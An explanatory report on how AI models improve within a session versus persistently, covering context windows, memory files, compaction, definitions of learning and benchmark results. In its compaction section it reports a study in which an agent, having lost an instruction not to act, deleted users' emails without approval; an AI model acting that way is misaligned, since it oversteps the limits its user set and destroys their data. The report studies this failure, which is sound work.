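# Learning within a session and learning that persists: how the two differ in AI models and how each is tested

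## Weights, context and sessions: what can change in an AI system

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI assistant is such a model together with the software that lets people talk to it and give it work. Users often say that an assistant has learned something, but the word needs care. Suppose someone in a British office uses an assistant to draft letters to customers. In each of the first three letters, the assistant writes the month before the day in the date, and the user corrects it. It then writes the date correctly in the other twenty letters that afternoon. The next morning, the user asks for a letter in a new conversation, and the assistant puts the month before the day again.

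The user's corrections improved how the assistant wrote the date, and the improvement carried over to letters that the user never had to correct. A teacher who saw this in a pupil would say the pupil had learned. By nine the next morning the improvement was gone, and the same teacher might take that back. Before debating whether to call this learning, it helps to know what changed inside the system during the afternoon and what had gone by the morning.

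### The parts of an assistant

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that do not change in ordinary use. The three corrections did not change any of them. The only other thing that shapes the next output is the context, the text that the model receives for that output. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once.

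A model keeps nothing between one output and the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, from a prompt $p$ to an answer $a$. Anything missing from $p$ cannot affect $a$. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Conversation state*, likewise explains that each request for text is independent, and that a conversation works because the developer's program sends the earlier messages again with the new one. Its example is a knock-knock joke, whose last line makes no sense without the earlier ones.

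The assistant could apply the user's three corrections all afternoon even though the model itself had not remembered them. When the user asked for the twentieth letter, the model received the conversation so far, including the corrections, followed by the new request.

The harness is the software that does this sending. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds the context, runs the model's actions (such as opening a file or searching the web) and keeps its files. It also puts more into the context than most users see. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the context holds standing instructions, notes from earlier work, tool names and short descriptions of skills before the user types anything. Skills are written procedures that the assistant can load when a task calls for them. The notes come from a memory store,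 a set of notes or records that the harness keeps outside the weights and loads into later contexts.

### What is left when a conversation ends

A session is a stretch of use over which the harness carries one context forward. A restart begins a new session with an empty context and keeps only what was stored outside the old one. Anthropic describes Claude Code this way: sessions are independent, and each new one begins without the conversation history of earlier ones. A restart does not change the weights or the harness, and it leaves the memory store as the last session left it. The old context is gone, and in the office example it was the only place that held the corrections.

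A memory store could have carried the office user's correction into the next session. Claude Code has a file of instructions that people write, called CLAUDE.md, and a set of notes that the model writes from the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic advises people to add a line to CLAUDE.md when they find themselves retyping a correction from the last session, which is the office user's situation. If the words "day before month" were in either place, the harness could put them into the next morning's context, and the date would probably come out right without any change to the weights. The model may still fail to follow the line, because it reads it as it reads any other text, and the harness may fail to load it. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the model's notes, whichever is less.

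If the office user had reopened yesterday's conversation, the corrections would have come back, even though a night had passed. According to *Work with sessions*, Anthropic's software saves each session to disk, and an agent that returns to a session regains its full earlier context. This is resuming a session, and it differs from a restart however long the gap. The saved transcript affects no output until the harness loads it. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period, but the model's notes stay until a person or the model edits or deletes them.

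### Compaction

Long sessions reach the limit of the context window. An assistant that reads files and runs programs accumulates text quickly. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of several hundred thousand tokens per run for some long programming tasks. Most harnesses compact the context when it nears the limit, usually at 90 to 95 per cent of the window. The harness prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the history, and starts a new context containing the summary. The user continues in the same conversation and may not notice the change. Anthropic tells its users that a full context window does not end the session.

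Mechanically, though, compaction is close to a restart. The model gets a new context, and all that carries over from the old one is the summary and any files that the harness reloads. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in the rest of the session, even if the harness keeps the full transcript in storage. Going back to the transcript every time would be too slow and expensive. In their example of a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history, a fresh summary of 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for every question the user asked, at the prices and speed of the model Claude Fable 5. So the harness carries the old summary forward, and the next compaction summarises a text that already contains a summary. With OpenAI's version, the user cannot check what was kept,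 because the item that carries the earlier state forward is not meant for people to read.

Compaction often drops the kind of instruction that the office user typed. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when prompted with a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. The missing instruction may therefore be only part of the problem. In the session printed in the paper, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting emails.

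In their wider test, Wang and colleagues found that summarising methods kept an average of 17 per cent of such instructions. The test was harsh, since most of the summarisers were open models, some of them small, and the instruction appeared only once, at the start of a very long context. In two of the three settings, the researchers had built that context by joining separate conversations. Salle and colleagues used stronger models on realistic work and found smaller but still considerable losses. In one set of tasks, the prompt gave three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

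Yet for the two models with the largest windows, compacting earlier and more often did not measurably lower the scores. Salle and colleagues' explanation is that the agent could reread its work from disk, while the rules were only in the context. In records of real users' sessions, they also found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

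A correction about dates is an instruction about how to work, and compaction can lose such instructions. The office error could therefore have come back at four in the afternoon, in the same conversation, even though the user could still scroll up to all three corrections. This makes the boundary of a session less clear. It is still clearer to call a compacted conversation one session, since the harness carries some of the old context forward, and to keep "restart" for the clean break. But an improvement that outlasts a compaction may depend on the summary, which a restart also clears. A stored instruction can survive both. Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after compacting, so Anthropic tells users who have lost an instruction given in conversation to write it into that file.

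### A formula for what changes

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of whether agents get better over a series of professional tasks, offer a compact notation for all this:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is the weights and $s$ is the state that the system retains outside them, such as memories and skills. The experience $e$ is what the system can learn from, including records of its actions, their results and any feedback. The update $U$ is the procedure that turns the old weights and state into new ones, which can be a training run or a harness saving a note. The index $n$ counts updates rather than tasks or conversations, so one update can draw on many conversations and one task can contain several updates.

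An update to the weights is possible in principle after every conversation, but van Duijn and colleagues judge it too slow for most applications, where the user is waiting for a reply. The usual case is a frozen model, for which the formula reduces to

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

Only $s$ changes. All 17 systems that Zhao and colleagues tested worked this way. For an office assistant that takes notes, $e$ would be the three faulty letters with their corrections, and $s_{n+1}$ would be $s_n$ plus a line about dates.

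The assistant in the opening case took no notes, and there the notation is too coarse. When Zhao and colleagues spell out what the harness state contains, they include the model's current context in it. The afternoon's improvement is then a change in $s$, and a note on disk would be a change in $s$ as well, although the first had vanished by morning and the second would still have been there. To tell them apart, let $c$ stand for the context and let $s$ cover only what lies stored outside it:

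$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}, c_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, c_n, e_n)$$

This report adds the third term to the benchmark's formula. In this notation, the afternoon's corrections changed only $c$. A compaction replaces $c$ with a shorter $c'$. A restart changes $(\theta, s, c)$ to $(\theta, s, \varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is an empty context. The harness then begins to fill the new context, partly from $s$.

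The line between $s$ and $c$ depends on how a particular harness works, and one can find it by starting a new session and checking what carries over. The distinction is meant only to show what carries over. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* that short-term and long-term memory are not separate components, and that a single store can serve as both, depending on when the system writes to it and reads from it. One can object on these grounds that the line is artificial, and the objection has some merit. The same sentence about dates can be in a file and in the context at once, and a saved transcript becomes context again when someone resumes the session.

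Files saved in one session can also affect the next. Zhao and colleagues assign work files and application records to the environment, outside both $\theta$ and $s$. If the assistant can open the folder where the user saved the twenty good letters, it may get the date format right the next morning by copying them, even with no note about dates in its memory store and no change to its weights.

### Four questions about any claim of learning

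Someone who reports that "the assistant learned to write the date" has left four things open.

1. What improved? It may be the date in letters like the ones the user corrected, or the date in any document, or the handling of British conventions in general. The afternoon's letters are evidence only for the narrowest of these.
2. Where is the change stored? It can be in the weights, in the memory store or in the context. Twenty correct dates look the same in all three cases, so watching the assistant work that afternoon would not settle it.
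3. What would erase it? A restart clears the context, and a compaction may remove the correction sooner. A note lasts until someone deletes it or the harness stops loading it. A change to the weights survives all of that, but later training can undo it and a replacement model will not have it.
4. Whom does it reach? The corrections reached one user in one conversation. In Claude Code the model's own notes stay on one machine, while a project's instruction file can go to everyone on the team along with the code. A change to the weights reaches every user whom the developer serves with that version of the model, including people who wanted the month first.

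## What counts as learning, and whether it has to last

People who study learning disagree about what the word means, so whether the teacher should take back "learned" when the wrong dates return depends on the definition. Computer scientists have mostly defined learning as getting better at a task, and have said little about how long the improvement must last. Many psychologists, however, count only changes that last.

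### Getting better at a task

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, defined learning in *Why Should Machines Learn?* (Simon, 1983) as adaptive changes in a system, meaning changes that enable it to do the same task, or tasks from the same population, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time". Others in the field argued with this definition for years. It requires a change to last only until the next attempt, even if that comes ten seconds later.

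Scott (1983), in *Learning*, objected that defining learning as improvement at a task covers both too much and too little. Someone who puts a new blade in a razor will shave better next time but has not learned anything by doing so. Readers who are told that Scott was born on a Tuesday have learned a fact, though it is hard to think of a task it would help them with. Scott's own definition leaves out improvement and says that a system learns when it forms a "retrievable representation" of its interactions with its surroundings. "Retrievable" means that the system itself can find and interpret the record. Scott sets no minimum time for which the record must last.

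Others thought useless facts should not count as learning. In *On Rationality and Learning*, Doyle (1988) objected that if learning is just building representations, then memorising the shape of the 20,000th leaf one sees is learning, even though it only clutters the memory. Doyle instead defined learning as interpreting experience by making rational changes to one's mental state or operation. But Scott had already pointed out that nobody can tell in advance which facts will be useful. For example, a visitor who notices a town's library gains nothing of value until a stranger asks the way there.

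Students of machine learning now usually meet the definition of learning from computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook. Under that definition, as quoted in Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning*, a program has learned from experience $E$ if its performance on a class of tasks $T$, measured by $P$, improves with that experience. Anyone using the definition has to specify all three. For a program that plays draughts, $T$ could be playing draughts, $P$ the percentage of tournament games won, and $E$ a series of practice games.

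Whether a system counts as having learned can depend on the choice of $P$. Scott describes a draughts program by Arthur Samuel that played against weak opponents for a time and became better at beating them but worse at beating strong ones, so whether it learned depends on which games $P$ counts. The definition is also very broad. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland's *Machine Learning* (2017) point out that it covers an ordinary database, which answers queries better after its users have updated the entries. The definition also doesn't say how long an improvement must last, so the office assistant learned if $P$ is the share of correct dates in one afternoon's letters.

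### A relatively permanent change

The psychologists' definition requires learning to last. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, a review of about a century of experiments, define learning as "relatively permanent changes in behavior or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer". Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge or skill over time, such as weeks, months or years, and transfer as being able to use it in a range of relevant situations, not only those that match the training.

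According to Schmidt and Bjork (1992), before researchers agree that one way of practising has produced more learning than another, they usually require that the difference have some permanence or that it survive the removal of the condition that produced it. The second requirement matters when people practise with help. If a cricketer bowls better in a harness that holds the arm in place, the test of learning is how well the cricketer bowls without it.

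Robert Bjork is an author of all three of these works, so they would be expected to agree, but the idea also appears in other researchers' work. Gagne (1984) wrote that psychologists had long understood learning as a change of state that the person remembers and that makes a change in behaviour possible. *Fundamental distinctions and definitions in motor learning*, a Human Kinetics textbook extract on movement skills, describes learning as a gain in the capability for skilled action and treats relatively permanent gains in performance as evidence of it.

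On this view, learning is a change in what someone is able to do, which a trainer has to infer because nobody can observe it directly. Bjork (1999) says that a trainer sees performance during training, which is how quickly or accurately the learner can currently access the knowledge or skill.

A classic 1930 experiment with rats shows why psychologists distinguish learning from performance. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze once a day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, and another never did. The third found no food until day 11 and found it regularly from then on. According to Soderstrom and Bjork, the third group made as many errors as the group that never found food for the first ten days. Once the food appeared, its errors fell at once to about the level of the rats that had always found food. The rats had evidently been learning the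 maze before their behaviour showed it, which psychologists call latent learning.

Of the two computer science definitions, the rats had learned by day 10 under Simon's but not under Mitchell's. Simon wrote of changes that *enable* a system to do better, and the rats could have done better if they had had a reason to. Their performance had not improved, though, as Mitchell's definition requires.

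Fatigue can hide learning in the same way. In a 1969 ladder-climbing study that Soderstrom and Bjork review, people who practised with little rest climbed fewer rungs during training than people who rested more. When tested after a break, the group that had rested less had caught up.

### When the better practice score goes with worse memory

Performance can also improve without much corresponding learning. The psychologists Hogan and Kintsch showed this in 1971 with a list of 40 words. One group studied the list three times and then took a recall test, while another studied it once and took three tests. The group that studied more remembered more words at the end of the session, but the group that took more tests remembered more two days later.

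In 1978 Thompson, Wenger and Bartling repeated and extended the experiment. Soderstrom and Bjork report the share of words that people recalled:

| | After 5 minutes | After 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated study | 50% | 23% |
| Repeated testing | 28% | 25% |

After five minutes, the repeated-study group led by 22 points, so those scores alone would have favored repeated study. Two days later, the repeated-testing group led by two points, which is too small a difference to justify much of a recommendation on its own. The size of the losses is more informative, since the repeated-study group had lost 27 points and the repeated-testing group had lost 3.

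A later experiment found the same pattern over a longer gap. In 2003 Wheeler, Ewers and Buonanno had one group study a list of 40 words five times, while another studied it once and took four recall tests. The first group recalled far more words after five minutes but fewer after a week. Its recall was about 75 per cent lower at a week than at five minutes, compared with about 30 per cent lower for the other group. The researchers tested different people at the two delays. Recalling a word makes it easier to recall again, so an early test would have become part of the training.

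### The same test at a later time

These experiments share a design that Robert Rescorla, a psychologist who studied animal conditioning, set out as a general requirement for showing that learning has happened. The researcher gives groups different experiences at time 1, then gives them all the same test at time 2. Because the test conditions are the same, any difference between the groups at time 2 must come from what happened at time 1. If the conditions also differed, the result could come from either the earlier experiences or the test conditions.

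A 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan, also in Soderstrom and Bjork's review, shows how much can depend on the way people are tested after training. People learned three arm movements, each of which knocked over small wooden barriers in a set order, and practised each movement 18 times. One group practised one movement at a time, while the other practised the three in an unpredictable mixture and was slower throughout. The researchers then tested half of each group on movements in blocks and half on a mixture, so that they could separate the effect of the training from the effect of an easier test. They did this after ten minutes and again after ten days. Overall, the people who had practised the mixture were now faster, and their advantage was greatest when the test was also a mixture.

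The choice of comparison group at time 1 also matters. Suppose a researcher rings a bell before each meal and a dog begins to drool at the bell. The meals alone might have made the dog more excitable, so that any noise would make it drool. *Learning in Plants*, a review of claims that plants can learn, therefore recommends a control group that gets the same number of bells and meals, but unpaired. Similarly, a plant that stops folding its leaves after many touches may just be tired rather than have learned. If a new kind of stimulus makes the leaves fold again, tiredness is not the explanation.

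Rescorla's plan requires a gap between the experience and the test but does not specify its length, and the difference at time 2 does not have to be an improvement. A well-known demonstration with prism glasses, which shift everything a person sees to one side, illustrates both points. People who throw balls at a target while wearing the glasses miss at first, then correct their aim over some dozens of throws. When they take the glasses off, they miss on the opposite side, while people who have thrown the same number of balls in plain glasses do not. The two groups perform differently on the same test after different experiences, so the experience must have changed something in the throwers. The error disappears after a few more throws without the glasses.

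Many researchers who study movement call this motor adaptation, in which the body adjusts a movement it could already make to suit new conditions. They reserve "motor learning", or "skill learning", for gaining a new ability, such as juggling, that does not wear off when conditions return to normal. The distinction is not sharp, because people who put the prism glasses on again another day often correct their throws faster than the first time, even though their throwing had seemed normal in between.

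### Savings

Psychologists call this faster relearning "savings". Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first experiments on memory in 1885, used it to measure what remained of lists of nonsense syllables that he had once known by heart. He learned a list until he could recite it, waited, and learned it again. If $n_1$ is the number of repetitions needed the first time and $n_2$ the number needed the second time, then

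$$\text{savings} = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{n_1}$$

Someone who needs 20 repetitions to learn a list of syllables and 12 to relearn it a month later has savings of 40 per cent. Before relearning, that person may recall none of the syllables and so would score zero on a recall test. Ebbinghaus measured savings in time, and after 31 days he still saved about a fifth of the original learning time.

The measure also needs a control, because someone who learns lists for a month may become faster at learning any list. To rule this out, a researcher can compare relearning an old list with learning a new one of the same difficulty.

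Savings fit theories that separate what is in memory from what a person can retrieve. Soderstrom and Bjork describe one such theory, which Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992. In it, each memory has a storage strength, meaning how firmly it is connected to other memories, and a retrieval strength, meaning how easily it comes to mind. Retrieval strength governs present performance and can fall to almost nothing. Storage strength slows that fall and speeds up recovery when the person studies again. The Bjorks also assume that people never lose storage strength. Relearning experiments cannot establish this, because savings are evidence only that something remained in the cases tested.

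Extra practice can leave this kind of trace even after scores stop rising. In 1929 Krueger had people study words until they could recall them all, then had some of them continue for the same number of additional trials. Those who continued had no room to improve their scores, but they remembered more than the others on tests up to 28 days later. Other studies in the same review found that extra practice also speeds up relearning.

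### Three hard cases

Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., had epilepsy surgery in 1953 that removed parts of both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards he could hold a conversation, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Over three days, he made fewer errors with practice and kept most of his improvement from one day to the next, although each day he said he had never done the task before.

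H.M. learned by almost all of these definitions. He did the same task better the next time, his performance improved with experience, and the improvement lasted overnight. The only difficulty is Gagne's phrase about a change that the person remembers, but H.M. fits it if "remember" can mean retaining a skill as well as recalling an event. He also meets Scott's condition that the system must be able to retrieve its own record, if guiding the hand counts as retrieval. His case rules out any test that consists of asking the learner, because his answers would have led a researcher to conclude that he had learned nothing.

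Suppose a clerk can work out import duties, but only with a notebook of examples that the clerk wrote during the first month in the job. The notebook differs from the new razor blade in that the clerk made it from experience. If the system is the clerk together with the notebook, it has improved by both Simon's definition and Mitchell's, and it has built the kind of record that Scott describes. If the system is the clerk alone, one has to take the notebook away to test whether it has improved.

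Research on guided practice gives some reason to do so. In a 1968 study that Soderstrom and Bjork review, people practised following a target with a joystick. Those whose movements were physically guided by another person did better than the rest during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later they did worse than people who had practised without guidance, and no better than people who had only watched.

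A clerk's notebook may outlast anything the clerk remembers. A clerk who can't do the job without it has still produced something durable, and so has an AI system that stores notes. How long learning lasts is therefore a separate question from where it is stored. One could test how much of the improvement is in the notebook by giving it to a new clerk. If the new clerk does just as well with it, the notebook contains everything the job requires. If the new clerk can't follow the examples, the first clerk must have retained something that isn't written down.

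The definitions differ most plainly on a student who crams on Thursday, passes an exam on Friday and fails the same exam a month later. By Mitchell's definition, the student learned, as long as $P$ is Friday's mark. By the psychologists' definition, the student performed well on Friday but learned little. To apply Doyle's definition, one must first choose a time period, because a change of mind that is rational in the short run may not be in the long run.

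Friday's mark would not distinguish this student from one who had spread the studying over several days. In 1981 Bloom and Shuell had one group of high school students study French vocabulary for 30 minutes on a single day, and another for 10 minutes on each of three days. The groups scored almost the same on a test straight after their last session, but a week later the second group recalled more. The crammer's failure also doesn't prove that the student retained nothing. If the student retook the course and finished it in half the time, most people would want to say that some learning had survived.

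### The case for each kind of definition

Some psychologists define learning without requiring that it last. Jan De Houwer and Sean Hughes propose that a system has learned if regularities in its environment, such as repeated exposure to a stimulus or two stimuli that occur together, change the way it responds. They treat how long the change lasts as a separate question. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, the definition is meant to be a practical tool that helps researchers who study learning in different kinds of system share what they find. It still doesn't count every response to the environment as learning.

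A broad definition also avoids the question of where "relatively permanent" begins, which nobody has answered. Pan and Bjork give weeks, months and years as examples, but some of the experiments that support the distinction test people after two days, and Shea and Morgan saw the order of their groups reverse after ten minutes. If learning had to last, nobody could say on Friday whether the student had learned. The broad definition fits everyday speech too, since we say that people learn things and then forget them, as the crammer did.

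The people who say learning has to last are mostly interested in training. Schmidt and Bjork want to know which ways of practising have lasting effects and which have effects that vanish when the session ends, so it does not help them to call both effects learning. Soderstrom and Bjork add that the conditions that produce the most errors in training often produce the most learning, so a trainer who goes by practice scores may choose the worse method.

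Learners themselves mistake current performance for lasting learning. The British postal service commissioned a study of how to train its staff to type postcodes. Workers who spread their practice over more days retained the skill better, but they were less satisfied with their training because they could see they were falling behind those who practised for several hours a day. In a 2004 experiment, separate groups predicted how many word pairs they would recall immediately, after a day or after a week. Their predictions were about the same, although actual recall fell steeply with time.

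This is a good argument for testing later, but a weaker one for limiting the word "learning" to what lasts. Someone who prefers the broad definition can report the same findings by attaching a time to each claim. Five minutes after practice, the repeated-study group in the 1978 experiment had learned half the words. Two days later, it had kept less than half of those. Leaving out the time is misleading, because "they learned half the words" suggests they will still know them next week.

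## Improvement within a single session

The office assistant's twenty correct letters were an example of in-context learning, in which material in the context improves a model's performance without changing its weights.

### Working out a rule from two examples

Suppose a greengrocer invents a stock code and sends a model these three lines:

```
3 apples → AP6
5 pears → PE10
4 plums →
```

A capable model will continue with PL8. The first line alone fits several rules, because the 6 could be twice three, three plus three or the number of letters in "apples". Of these rules, only doubling also gives the 10 in the second line, since five plus three is eight and "pears" has five letters.

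The model receives all three lines as one input and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up most large language models. In each block, an attention layer first mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for the last arrow reflects the two finished pairs. A feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. After the last block, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, perhaps "PL", adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the "8".

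Without the first two lines, the same model would have had no way of knowing the code.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term "in-context learning". It introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and described two loops. In the outer loop, training on a large body of text gives the model a broad set of skills. The inner loop, called in-context learning, takes place while the model processes a single piece of text. Brown, Mann and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 worked examples, as many as its window of 2,048 tokens could hold. The usual way to adapt a model at the time was fine-tuning, which changes the weights and typically needed thousands of examples.

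In one test, Brown and colleagues asked language models to remove random symbols from a word. Scores rose with the number of examples in the context, and rose more steeply for larger models. The graphs look like learning curves, but, as they stressed, the models' weights never changed.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, left open whether the model was learning new tasks or recognising tasks it had met in training. Some of the paper's results look more like recognition. On a general knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent with no examples in the prompt, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with several. A few sample questions can hardly have taught it the answers to the others, so they probably showed it what kind of answer to give.

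Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar conclusion from theory in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. In the setting they analysed, in-context learning is more a matter of identifying the task than of learning it. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) cite experiments that support this view, in which models did a task accurately even though the examples had random answers. The greengrocer's code is harder to explain this way because nobody had used it before, although it is only a new combination of two familiar operations, taking the first two letters of a word and doubling a number.

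Lampinen and colleagues prefer a wider definition, under which in-context learning happens whenever earlier material in a sequence helps a model predict what comes later. This covers following an instruction, playing a role, working out what "it" refers to in a sentence, and using the office user's corrections. They also cite a finding that models learn later tasks faster than earlier ones when a context contains several related tasks in a row, which matters for long sessions.

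A model does not always use the information in its context well. The benchmark *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge from an accompanying text. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7 per cent of them, the highest score in the results published in February 2026. Two-line codes are an easy case by comparison, though newer models may do much better on the benchmark.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

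*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding context has exactly the same effect on a transformer block's output as removing the context and changing some of the block's weights.

Let $x$ be the token that the model is processing and $C$ the context before it. The attention layer produces $A(C, x)$ when the context is there and $A(x)$ when it is not. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix of weights, $W$. The aim is to find a change $\Delta W$ that makes up for the missing context:

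$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C, x)$$

Many changes would do this. Provided that $A(x)$ is not zero, the smallest is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{T}}{\|A(x)\|^{2}}$$

The formula multiplies the change that the context makes to the attention layer's output by $W$, then spreads the result over the weights in proportion to $A(x)$. The $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a matrix, and the denominator is the squared length of $A(x)$.

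The formula can be checked with single numbers. Let $W = 2$, $A(x) = 3$ and $A(C,x) = 4.5$. With the context, the network computes $2 \times 4.5 = 9$. The formula gives $\Delta W = 2 \times 1.5 \times 3 / 9 = 1$, so without the context the changed network computes $(2 + 1) \times 3 = 9$. With real vectors, $\Delta W$ is a rank-one matrix, so it changes $W$'s output for inputs along one direction but not for inputs at right angles to that direction.

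Running a model does not actually change its weights. Dherin and colleagues call this update implicit because the ordinary computation gives the same output as one in which the weights had changed. When they calculated the weight changes for a small ten-layer transformer and applied them, the output matched the ordinary one to about one part in a million.

The equivalence holds for any text and any weights, including the random weights of a model before training, so it does not explain why models learn well from examples. To connect it with learning, Dherin and colleagues treated the examples as arriving one at a time and examined how the implicit weights changed. Under simplifying assumptions, with suitably chosen weights, the change is identical to one step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which shifts weights in the direction that reduces error. They also took a transformer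 trained to fit straight-line relationships and fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the same examples they had put in its context. Fine-tuning and context reduced the error in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. This is good evidence for small models on a simple mathematical task, but that setting is very different from an assistant reading a user's corrections.

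In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), Goldwaser and colleagues extended the proof to blocks like those in Google's Gemma models. They noted that the calculation becomes unstable when the computer stores numbers at low precision.

The formula still leaves a real difference between context and weights, because $\Delta W$ depends on $x$. Each new token needs a different change, and in general no single set of altered weights matches the context exactly. For a one-layer model, Dherin and colleagues found a fixed change that approximated the context's effect, and it worked better on new inputs as they fitted it to more inputs. Someone could save such a change, but that would be a real update to the weights, as in test-time training, where a system adjusts its weights while in use.

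The second reason is that restarting with an empty context returns the model to the weights it had after training. With no context, $A(C,x)$ equals $A(x)$, so $\Delta W$ is zero.

### Testing in-context learning against a definition

On a traditional view, a model with frozen weights cannot learn. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that deployed models do not learn in the conventional machine-learning sense, and that one can interpret in-context learning as completing a pattern. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), de Wynter instead asks whether in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning.

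The definition comes from the theory of probably approximately correct learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner $f$ sees labelled examples and then has to label new items. It has learned the task if, for a set of test items $E$,

$$\Pr[\text{error}(f, E) \le \varepsilon] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\text{error}(f,E)$ is the share of items that the learner gets wrong, $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable share, and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The definition does not specify how the learner works or where it stores what it has learned. A frozen model can therefore count as a learner, with the instruction, the examples and the new item as its input. It learns a particular task if its errors stay within the bound.

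de Wynter requires the bound to hold even when the test items come from a different distribution, meaning a different mix of cases, from the examples. A model that sees examples of small mazes should also cope with large ones. De Wynter presents this as a rewording of Valiant's definition, but the usual version tests a learner only on the distribution that supplied its examples. The experiments therefore hold in-context learning to a stricter standard than the theory normally does.

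De Wynter's experiments covered four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE). The nine tasks included deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. The data contained as little ordinary language as possible, so that the models had to rely on the examples. Each prompt contained between 0 and 100 examples. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5 per cent of the items, so a model that had learned the rule could score at most 95 per cent, and a higher score would suggest memorisation. The main results cover 1.89 million predictions per model.

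More examples generally helped, and average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 of them, many more than the term "few-shot" suggests. With that many examples, the wording of the instruction hardly mattered. When De Wynter replaced the instruction with random words, accuracy started low but came close to that achieved with a sensible instruction as the number of examples grew. Scrambling the words in the worked examples as well reduced accuracy far more, and the average stayed at about 23 per cent.

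Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. With the best type of prompt, the models averaged 94 per cent at finding a fixed pattern in a string, which is practically solving it. On the maze task they averaged 63 per cent, although in theory the same simple kind of machine can do both. On calculating a vending machine's final balance, they scored 16 per cent, and more examples made almost no difference.

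Accuracy also fell as the test items became less like the examples. It fell most when the prompt had the model write out its reasoning in steps, even though such prompts worked best on four of the tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense but not a robust form of it, because the models pick up patterns in the examples that may not hold elsewhere.

This finding has two limitations. Older methods such as decision trees also did worse on unfamiliar distributions in all but one of the tasks where de Wynter tried them, so the weakness is not unique to language models. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since become standard. De Wynter expects them to do better on these tasks, though still unevenly. The finding is a reason not to assume that the office assistant will apply corrections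 made in letters to invoices, even within the same afternoon.

### The same tasks with and without a history

In each of de Wynter's tests, a model answered one prompt. An assistant at work may complete dozens of tasks in a session, with the record of earlier tasks still in its context. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured the effect of that history by giving agents the same tasks under two conditions. Agents either started each task in a fresh session or worked through a whole series without a reset.

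The tasks and grading came unchanged from two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro. GAIA2 simulates a smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. It supplied 160 tasks on finding information and 95 on carrying out actions, in series of 4 to 20. SWE-Bench Pro consists of real problems in software projects. It supplied 420 tasks from 11 projects, with up to 40 in one session. In each condition, each agent attempted every GAIA2 task five times and every SWE-Bench Pro task three times.

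The table gives average success rates in per cent, first for fresh sessions and then for the long session. The gain, in brackets, is the second rate minus the first.

| | GAIA2, finding information | GAIA2, carrying out actions | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 87.6, 86.2 (−1.4) | 83.2, 80.2 (−3.0) | 51.0, 50.2 (−0.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2, 92.1 (+1.9) | 70.9, 68.2 (−2.7) | 53.8, 53.6 (−0.2) |
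| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3, 76.0 (−5.3) | 70.1, 63.8 (−6.3) | 50.4, 44.3 (−6.1) |

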